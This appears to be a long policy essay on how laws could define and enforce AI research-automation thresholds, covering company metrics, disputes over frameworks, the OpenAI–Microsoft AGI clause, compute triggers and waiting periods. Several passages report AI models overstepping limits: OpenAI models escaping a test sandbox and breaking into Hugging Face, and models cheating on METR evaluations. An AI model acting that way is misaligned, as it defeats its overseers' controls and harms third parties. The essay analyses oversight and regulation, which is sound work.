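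On November 9, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the next day the company amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

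Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Whether a law applied, though, would have depended on its wording. A law that covered an expected doubling would have applied from November 10. If the law had required an observed doubling, whether it applied would still be in dispute. A law based on the abilities of a released model would not have applied.

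There is a good argument for counting expectations, because benchmark scores describe research that the company finished months ago, and a regulator who waits for the trend to become clear will be late. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had previously recognized an acceleration only afterward. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The prospectus does not name the future models, or say how fast Anthropic expects progress to be or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that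 the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's announcement does not prove that companies would report their own crossings under a law. A company selling shares can face lawsuits over serious risks it leaves out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose this one early. The crossing also required little of Anthropic. The policy calls for security projects, better logs, alignment tests and public reports, but Anthropic declines to promise the more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry. It did later delay its next big training run from November to January, but Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as a proactive step. If the same finding had meant a compulsory pause, the company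 would have had a strong reason to interpret "expect" more narrowly.

### What business records can show

A law could rely on the records behind a company's conclusion instead of the conclusion itself. The most widely quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Earlier that year, Alphabet said that AI wrote 50% of Google's new code.

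AI can write a high share of a company's code whether or not the company's output has grown. Suppose a company's engineers used to write 100,000 lines of code a month. If they now write 20,000 and the AI writes 80,000, the AI's share is 80% and the company produces no more code than before. If they still write 100,000 and the AI adds 400,000, the share is also 80%, but output has grown fivefold. The share also doesn't show whether the code was any good or whether the company's models improved faster.

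Anthropic's own figures show a gap between how much code AI writes and how much it speeds up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the merged code, but the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic's index of the AI research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude was rated as leading.

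Staff estimates are higher still. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These were informal polls on the company's chat system, and people tend to be poor judges of their own speed. Even if the figure is accurate, progress could be only twice as fast as usual if researchers spent much of their time waiting for experiments, or if their extra work was less valuable than what they did before. Research may also have sped up without the better models having appeared yet. In that case, the records would give an earlier warning than any measure of progress.

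*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics because no single one is reliable enough. Some come from experiments, such as comparing how human, AI and mixed teams do on the same tasks. Others come from surveys or ordinary operations. The metrics below would be the most useful to an agency interested in coding, but a company could offer an innocent explanation for its results on each.

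| Record | What might suggest automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less time writing code, more time reviewing it | New priorities, or badly labeled hours |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | AI can merge code or start experiments alone | Looser rules, with no change in ability |
| Defects, sorted by how closely people reviewed the work | Unreviewed AI code has no more faults than reviewed code | The company leaves only easy work unreviewed |
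| Number and seniority of researchers | Fewer people for the same output | A bad year, or a rival hiring them away |
| Use of computing power | More of it goes to running AI inside the company | Cheaper chips, or fewer customers |
| Computing as a share of research spending | The share rises | The company bought more chips |

The last row is easy to misread because computing's share of spending can rise without any change in how researchers work. If a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $9 billion on computing, computing's share is 90%. Doubling the computing budget raises it to about 95%.

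Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for several of these metrics, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would help Congress see a trend, but they could not show that a particular company had crossed a threshold. Company-level records of staff and computing power would be more useful, because the definition of a superhuman coder depends on those facts about the company. An agency would still need to test whether the AI could do the work.

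### Could records prove that a company has an automated coder?

The automated coder milestone looks better suited to a test based on company records because it concerns a business decision about whether a company would rather give up its software engineers or its coding AI. But a company normally keeps both, so its records would not normally show which it would give up.

Two hypothetical companies each complete 1,000 software projects a year with 500 engineers and plenty of AI. Without AI, either company's engineers would complete 400. At the first company, the AI would complete only 100 projects without the engineers, so the company would much rather lose the AI. At the second, the AI alone would complete 450, so if the AI and the engineers cost about the same, the company would rather lose the engineers, which means it has an automated coder. Both companies have the same payroll, the same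 output and perhaps the same share of AI-written code. Neither company's records show how many projects its AI would complete alone, because neither has ever tried working without engineers.

OpenAI's spending also doesn't show whether it would rather give up the AI or its researchers. At October's rate of $2,400 a day, its median researcher would use $600,000 worth of AI over 250 working days, which suggests only that OpenAI thinks the AI is worth a lot in addition to the researcher.

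Some company records would come closer to testing whether AI has reached the milestone. If the AI tools failed for a week, the company's logs would show how much its engineers produced without them, although engineers who expect the tools back soon may wait for them. Logs of projects that AI completed without any human coder would be better evidence, especially if the company had similar projects from before it used AI. A company would probably give AI its easiest projects first, so an agency would have to compare projects of equal difficulty.

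Courts do decide questions like this. To award lost profits, for example, a judge has to estimate how a business would have done if the harmful act had not happened. A court could use logs, budgets and internal emails to find that a company would more likely than not have kept the AI and let the engineers go. That might be good enough for a lawsuit years later, but it would be a poor way to tell a company on a given day that it has to file a report. Executives who knew about the rule would also stop writing emails about whether they would rather keep the AI or the engineers.

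### When a duty depends on the figures

Company metrics have several advantages over an outside test. They cost little because the company already collects many of them. They also measure work on real codebases, and a model cannot memorize the answers to future projects. The records can include models that nobody outside the company has seen. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the estimated speedup at Anthropic was about 1.7 times in an earlier system card and rose to about 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. An evaluator limited to public models could have missed that change.

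These advantages depend on the company having no strong reason to change the figures. At present, companies have, if anything, a reason to exaggerate them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan, so evidence of automation may please investors. If a law imposed a pause at a certain level of automation, the company would instead want the figures to be low. They might then fall when the law took effect, even though the technology had not changed.

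A company could do this without lying. Suppose AI drafts 80,000 of the 100,000 lines that a company merges in a month, and engineers then make small changes to 50,000 of those 80,000. The share "written by AI" is 80% if the phrase means that AI produced the first draft, and 30% if it means that no person changed the line afterward. Both definitions are reasonable, and the company could choose the second. It could also make engineers click a button to approve each change, which would reduce "unreviewed" work without adding much review. The index of work that Claude "leads" would be even easier to adjust, because it depends on Anthropic's own categories and on which model does the rating.

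Companies can also put their real ambitions in a different document from the one the law enforces. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks so that the policy can stay focused on the most important measures. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the separate framework weaker and objects that it has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's reason may be sincere, but a law that enforced "the developer's framework" would still enforce whichever document the developer had written with that law in mind.

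People and companies that report their own income face the same temptation, and tax law controls it fairly well. It defines income, requires them to keep receipts, and lets the government compare their returns with reports from banks and employers. A law on AI metrics could similarly define "written by AI", require companies to preserve the logs behind the figure, and make them report under both the old and new definitions for a year after any change. Payroll records and chip invoices would help inspectors check the totals, because companies keep them for other reasons. Anthropic's policy already includes a plan to centralize logs of all its critical AI development, and Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access to companies. Both would make such checks easier.

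The law would first have to require companies to keep records. The House bill that would let NIST's testers ask for automation metrics suggests that companies disclose figures they already keep, so a company that disliked the request could keep fewer. Companies would also be much more likely to report honestly if a high figure led only to a closer look. If an agency sent in testers after a jump in unreviewed AI code, the company would lose little by admitting to the jump. If the same jump stopped a training run, the company might do better to pay a fine for poor records than to keep good ones, so the penalty for missing logs would have to be large enough to make keeping them the better choice.

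## How do disputes over whether a line was crossed arise, and how could they be settled?

A company near the line will have reasons to dispute which side it is on, whether the law relies on an outside test or on the company's own records. Such disputes have already arisen over company policies, a private contract and a state law. They are usually about what the words mean, whether the measurement is sound, which system the testers used, when the line was crossed, or who has to prove it.

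A dispute over the wording of a safety threshold broke out in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at which the company had promised to halt further development. A model can reach that level by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the line. But he acknowledged that the phrase might require more serious flaws than the ones the models had used. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical.

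A precise number does not prevent this kind of argument. In August 2025, xAI adopted a policy against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

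Google's case was about which system its safety evaluations covered. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean that Google had pointed to an evaluation of a different system.

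Measurement and timing cause disputes even when everyone agrees on which system is in question. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating. Researchers disagreed about when Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research, and a few months' difference would matter under a law with daily fines.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

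For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on an AI milestone. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows how the definition of AGI changed. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is reasonable as a mission statement, but it does not specify which humans, which work or how to measure "most". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI. It also stood to gain from doing so, because Microsoft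 would lose its rights.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test concerned profits that the systems could earn, so an accountant could not have settled it by checking what they had already earned. If OpenAI had announced that its newest model could eventually earn $100 billion, Microsoft could have disputed the forecast.

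In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced the effect that a declaration would have on Microsoft's rights. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

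In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they revised the contract. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts this as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032, replacing its exclusive one, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is dead. OpenAI is not known to have declared AGI before the revision, so the panel probably never had a case to decide.

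The companies replaced a question about AI with dates and a payment cap. Two businesses can do that if both prefer certainty, but a company and a regulator cannot agree to ignore a statute.

A legislature that copied the panel would also need to change it, because the panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. That suited a contract in which OpenAI benefited from declaring AGI. Under a coding trigger, a company would usually benefit from saying nothing, so an agency or an outside tester would need the power to bring a case to the panel. The panel would also need a better question to decide, because the companies' experts would have been ruling on a profit forecast if the $100 billion test was still in force in October 2025.

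### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, took effect in January 2026. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classified as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required.

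The accusation depends on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that describes the risk at each threshold in one column and the safeguards in another. The safeguards for High cybersecurity include protections against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. The safeguards column sets no further condition, but the risk column describes models that escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction.

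The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column, and OpenAI relied on the risk column. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

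Critics including Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. OpenAI's claim that the text was ambiguous has some independent support, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, listed the same safeguards and added "probably".

Another part of the framework favors the Midas Project. It lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. That suggests OpenAI could cite a lack of autonomy in a report on its safeguards, but not as a reason to skip the report. On this reading, OpenAI might have complied with a few pages of evidence. But OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterward, would not have been adequate for such a report.

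Even if OpenAI interpreted the wording correctly, it still needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no robust test for that. It relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, backed by the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked autonomy.

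The safety report contains evidence for both sides. CAISI, which had early access, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a separate outside test of multi-stage attacks. That test used a "near-final" version, so a lawyer could have questioned whether the result applied to the model OpenAI released.

A company writes its own safety framework, whereas in most disputes over unclear rules, the government wrote the rule and the company complains that it had no fair warning. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a safety framework similarly, but no court is known to have decided this under SB 53. A legislature could settle the question by requiring courts to read a framework as a reasonable outsider would have read it on the day it was published.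 The company could still clarify its intentions, but only for later models.

No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the allegation. In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In the autumn it served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of what it called a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 the state sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026).

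SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The duty to report covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The law's wording therefore left little room for dispute in July, but it did not cover the event that most alarmed people.

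The text behind the February allegation lost much of its legal importance in May, when OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the company's framework under California's SB 53, much as Anthropic had done with its own compliance document. In it, OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. If the law had required that approach for long-range autonomy in February, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case.

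### A score of 74% and a score of 86%

A coding trigger would produce the same kinds of argument. Suppose a law orders a developer to stop training more capable models once its AI can complete 80% of a fixed set of month-long coding tasks. The developer runs the official test of 50 tasks and reports 37 passes, or 74%. CAISI runs the same tasks and counts 43, or 86%.

CAISI sends the company a notice with its results for every task and gives it 30 days to reply. The two sides compare records and find that they disagree on six tasks:

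- On three, the developer had tested the version its engineers started using in April, and CAISI had tested a better version from June.
- On two, CAISI's reviewers had accepted code that the developer's reviewers considered impossible to maintain.
- On one, the model had succeeded in CAISI's run and failed in the developer's.

The engineers now use the June version, so CAISI should win the argument about the first three tasks. If the developer wins on the other three, the score is 40 out of 50, which is exactly on the 80% line, even though nobody has cheated or made a foolish mistake.

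The obvious next step is a retest, in which CAISI runs the June version on 83 sealed tasks that neither side has used, with the harness that the company's engineers use. The AI is allowed as much time as the engineer would need, so the runs take up to a month, and reviewing the code takes another two weeks. The runs cost about $2 million in computing, by the estimates used earlier. This schedule is possible only if the agency already has spare tasks with human results.

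The system passes 70 of the 83 tasks, or 84%. The company objects that some tasks are faulty, which is quite likely given how many faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. A panel of three experts spends two months reviewing the objections and throws out three tasks, two of which the system had passed. That leaves 68 passes out of 80, or 85%.

The Commerce Department takes a month to consider the panel's report and issue a finding. For the reasons the Supreme Court gave in the coal cases, the department has to make the decision itself, with the panel as an adviser. The company then goes to court. The judge decides whether the "system" in the statute means the model alone or the model with the company's harness, and will probably defer to the department on whether the reviewers graded the code sensibly. If the department has explained its finding poorly, the judge may send it back, and the department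 will need more months to fix it.

The winner depends mostly on what the statute says about proof:

| What the statute requires | Winner on the first test, at 80% | Winner after the retest, at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| The agency must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 80% | Company | Company |
| The agency must show that a true rate above 80% is more likely than not | Company, since the evidence is even | Agency |
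| The company must show that a true rate below 80% is more likely than not | Agency, since the evidence is even | Agency |
| The company must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 80% | Agency | Agency |

The retest and the panel change the winner in only one of the four rows. In the top row, the company would have won with any score from its own 74% to CAISI's 86%, because 50 tasks are too few to prove a crossing at those scores. In the bottom row, CAISI would have won with any score in that range. A better retest result for the losing side could have changed the winner in either row. With 80 tasks and a 5% chance of error, the agency would have needed at least 71 passes to prove the system was over the line, and the company would have needed 57 or fewer to prove it was under.

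The burden of proof also affects how the company behaves. The company gains from every missing log and faulty task if the agency has to prove the crossing, but has a reason to hand over its records and ask for a quick retest if it has to disprove the crossing itself. The company's control of the model, the harness and the logs is a good argument for making it prove at least the facts that only it can know, such as which version its engineers were using in June.

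### The cost of delay

In this example the company receives a finding five and a half months after the notice. If a court case takes another year and the duty doesn't apply until the result, the total delay is 17 and a half months. If the length of tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models will by then handle tasks about 29 times as long as the newest models could at the time of the notice.

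The February allegation shows how quickly a model can be superseded while a dispute over it continues. By July OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and was testing a stronger model. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston pointed out that OpenAI could hardly claim they lacked long-range autonomy. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI considers it unnecessary to update a safety report if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

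A company could even argue that a case about a retired model is moot, and American courts normally dismiss moot cases. They make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but always end too soon for a court to decide. The presumption that a model's successors are over the line if the model itself was would also help prevent dismissal. Still, a ruling about the June version would do little to reduce a danger that had existed since June.

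There are several ways to shorten the process, or to reduce the harm done while it runs. The times below use the assumptions in the example:

| Arrangement | Time from notice until the pause | Growth in task length by then | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause waits for the court | 17.5 months | about 29 times | The case outlives the model |
| Protocol agreed in advance: one retest, then a finding | 3.5 months | about 2 times | The protocol may contain a mistake |
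| The same, with a neutral panel | 5.5 months | about 3 times | Few experts are independent |
| Grey zone: closer testing now, decision at the next six-monthly test | 6 months | about 3 times | A company may try to stay in the zone |
| Interim duties during the appeal | None for the interim duties; 17.5 months for the pause | None, or about 29 times | Light duties may not be enough |

The easiest remedy is a protocol agreed before anyone runs a test. The agency and the companies would settle which version counts, which harness to use, how many reviewers look at each answer, and what happens to a faulty task. They would also agree that if two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, a single retest replaces both.

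Anti-doping authorities similarly divide an athlete's urine sample between two bottles, and if the athlete disputes the result from the first, a laboratory tests the second. A tester could seal a copy of the model, with its harness and settings, on the day of the first test. A later argument about the June version would then at least concern the version that existed in June. The protocol would have prevented the disagreement over the first three tasks in the example, and probably the two about maintainable code. It cannot eliminate chance, and it would not help if the agreed tasks turned out to be a poor measure of coding.

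A neutral panel is most useful for that sort of technical problem because its members can read the AI's code and decide whether a hidden test was unfair, which few judges could do. The best-qualified people tend to work for AI companies, hold shares in them, or rely on them for access, so finding independent members could take longer than hearing the case. The government could save that time by appointing a standing panel before any dispute arises and publishing each member's interests.

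A court, rather than the panel, should decide what the statute means, because an answer to a question such as whether "system" includes the harness would apply to every later model. This can happen before any model crosses the line. A federal agency can issue a declaratory order to remove uncertainty about a legal question, and a company can usually ask a court to review the order. Later disputes would then be about measurements, which a panel can handle in weeks or months.

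A grey zone would make a single percentage point matter less. On a 50-task test, where scores from 70% to 90% are inconclusive, a law could require closer testing in that range and impose the pause only above it. All the scores in the example, from the developer's 74% to CAISI's 86%, would fall in the grey zone, so neither side would gain much by disputing the six tasks.

Companies would still argue over whether a score was 90% or 92%. They might also be content to stay in the inconclusive zone, or even submit a weaker harness to do so. The law could limit this by allowing each company only one inconclusive result. If the next test, with more tasks, was also inconclusive, the company would have to prove that its system was below the bar. The delay in the table would then be at most six months per company, which is still enough time for the length of tasks that AI can complete to triple.

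Interim duties apply while the two sides argue. Under American safety law, an ordinary employer that contests a citation in good faith usually does not have to fix the hazard until the case ends, while a mine operator generally has to fix it in the meantime. The mining rule makes sense for duties that impose little burden and that a company can drop if it wins. From the day of CAISI's notice, the developer could have to file a report, keep its logs, preserve a copy of each new version and let government testers observe its research.

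A pause is harder to impose during an appeal, because a company that wins a year later cannot regain its lead. Federal courts deciding whether to suspend an order consider who is likely to win, whether the company would suffer irreparable harm, and the effect on others and the public. Both an AI company and the government could make a strong argument about harm. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has already asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing frontier models unless an outside party oversees the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

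Uthmeier's condition suggests a more moderate interim duty. The developer in the example could keep training during the appeal, as long as outside testers had access to each new version. If a version scored above the grey zone, the agency could ask the judge for an immediate pause and would have much better evidence than two scores of 74% and 86%.

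## Would a simpler or layered trigger work better?

A law could avoid most disputes over scores by relying on something easier to measure than coding skill, such as the size of a training run, a company's revenue, or the number of days since a model finished training. These proxies are simple to apply, and a company can usually predict the result. But they may have little to do with whether an AI system can replace the company's engineers.

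### Compute and revenue

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, uses the same two thresholds.

An inspector can check the size of a training run in two ways. For ordinary training on text, the number of operations is roughly:

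operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. The inspector can check this figure against the hardware. If the company used 50,000 chips that each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run should have taken about 69 days. If the company's electricity bills show 20 days, at least one of these figures is wrong. The company can do the same calculation before it starts training, so it can know in advance whether the model will be over the threshold.

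The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to its coding ability. A video generator that took 10^26 operations to train may be unable to write a program, while a smaller model trained mostly on code may be very good at it. The connection also weakens every year. In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss the new model. As chips get cheaper, more companies will also train models that exceed the threshold but are nowhere near the best.

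SB 53 deals with this rather weakly. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Revenue is even easier to check, since accountants already audit it, and a revenue threshold exempts small companies. But it can miss a company that uses its best coding system only internally, so research spending would be a better guide. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. A system's abilities depend more and more on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, so criteria based on the model alone go out of date and may be hard to update. The paper adds that American law often regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products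 change quickly.

Their argument fits the superhuman coder well, because most of that definition concerns the company. It is a good answer to who should have duties, but it doesn't help decide when a company has crossed the line, because two companies with the same budget can be years apart in how much of their coding is done by AI.

According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed a different simple measure for pacing the frontier, the perplexity of its base models, and has published how that figure has changed over time. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or solve problems. Perplexity measures how well it predicts, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

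A trigger based on base-model perplexity would spare an agency the need for engineers, graders and month-long tasks. But it wouldn't measure any of the coding skill that a model gains in the later stages of training. Perplexity also depends on which text the tester picks and how the model divides it into tokens, so an agency would have to standardize both before comparing companies' models.

### How the EU AI Act classifies models

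The EU AI Act combines a loose capability with an exact compute figure. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing them, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents. The classification works as follows:

1. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
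2. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has these capabilities. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will.
3. The company can argue, along with its notification, that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.
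4. The Commission can also designate a model that is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data and computing power, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its number of users.
5. The Commission can change the compute figure, add benchmarks and amend Annex XIII through a "delegated act". The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period either of them can extend by another three.

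This arrangement gives companies a clear number without binding the Commission to it. The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the company.

So far the EU seems to have relied almost entirely on the compute figure. Its law leaves room for a coding score, but the EU has not yet had to defend one. No designation based on Annex XIII is publicly known, and neither is a delegated act that names benchmarks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain in detail how to count operations, but they set no threshold score on any test. A company whose model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations therefore can't look up how capable the model has to be before the Commission designates it.

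The definition of high-impact capabilities would also suit a coding trigger badly. It compares models with one another, which keeps it from going out of date but means it can't identify when models first reach a fixed level of ability. Suppose that in 2029 the best models can easily do all the coding at an AI company, and a cheaper model can only just do it. The cheaper model might not have "high-impact capabilities", because it is well behind the most advanced models, even though it could replace every engineer. In 2024, the best models met the definition but couldn't replace anyone.

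### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes a legal waiting period instead. In a passage reprinted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a spectrum of AI research automation. It runs from mundane uses, such as writing code to filter data, to "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He wants a principled way to draw a line between the two, and suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

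Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay stops a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one.

The main advantage of a waiting period is that nobody has to find the best engineer or decide what pass rate counts as a match. The wait applies to a new model whether it writes 30% of the company's code or all of it. It also gives outside testers time to examine the model before the model has any effect.

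It is harder to say how much a wait would slow research. If the length of tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then under a 14-day wait the newest models could finish tasks about 1.1 times as long as the models a company's researchers are allowed to use. That ratio rises to about 1.5 with a 60-day wait, 1.8 with a 90-day wait, and 5.7 under the AI Futures Project's rule, which would allow only models at least nine months old.

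The proposal still needs definitions, some of them difficult. A statute would first have to define which models are at the "frontier". One option is to use the criteria in the policy framework that Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities.

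*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on the conservative site Hot Air, complains that Anthropic's draft bill would burden small companies because it also uses a threshold of 10^25, about 1% of the computing behind today's leading models. If the bill keeps the framework's revenue and spending conditions, it would not burden most small companies. The complaint does show how much of the argument over a waiting period would shift to how to define "frontier".

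The phrase "significantly greater" creates another problem. If a company releases a slightly better model to its researchers every two weeks, none may be significantly better than the last. An agency could compare each model with the one that last completed a waiting period, but it would again need tests to measure the improvement. A simpler rule would make every newly trained model wait if it comes from a covered company and exceeds a compute threshold. This rule would need no coding test, but it would also delay models that are no better than the old ones.

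"Research on future models" may be the hardest term to define. Suppose an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in data-processing code that both the company's current product and its next training run use. The fix improves a product, which the proposal allows, and a future model, which it doesn't. Safety work is even harder to classify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment and security work, and that the company itself decides what belongs in those categories. Even an honest company would find this difficult. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it became one of the main ways to make chatbots more useful.

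Anthropic apparently also found it hard to write the idea into law. In remarks reprinted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the pacing ideas in Amodei's first essay were so new that his team was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. The second essay is more specific about the waiting period. It also asks an agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety measures, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that it gives no values for those thresholds.

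### Critics of the waiting period

Many critics think the wait is far too short. Häggström assumes that Anthropic would lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days, which he thinks is pitiful when the company could simply stop. On the same assumption, the proposed legal wait would gain 360 to 540 days, though he objects that Amodei won't adopt it unless competitors do.

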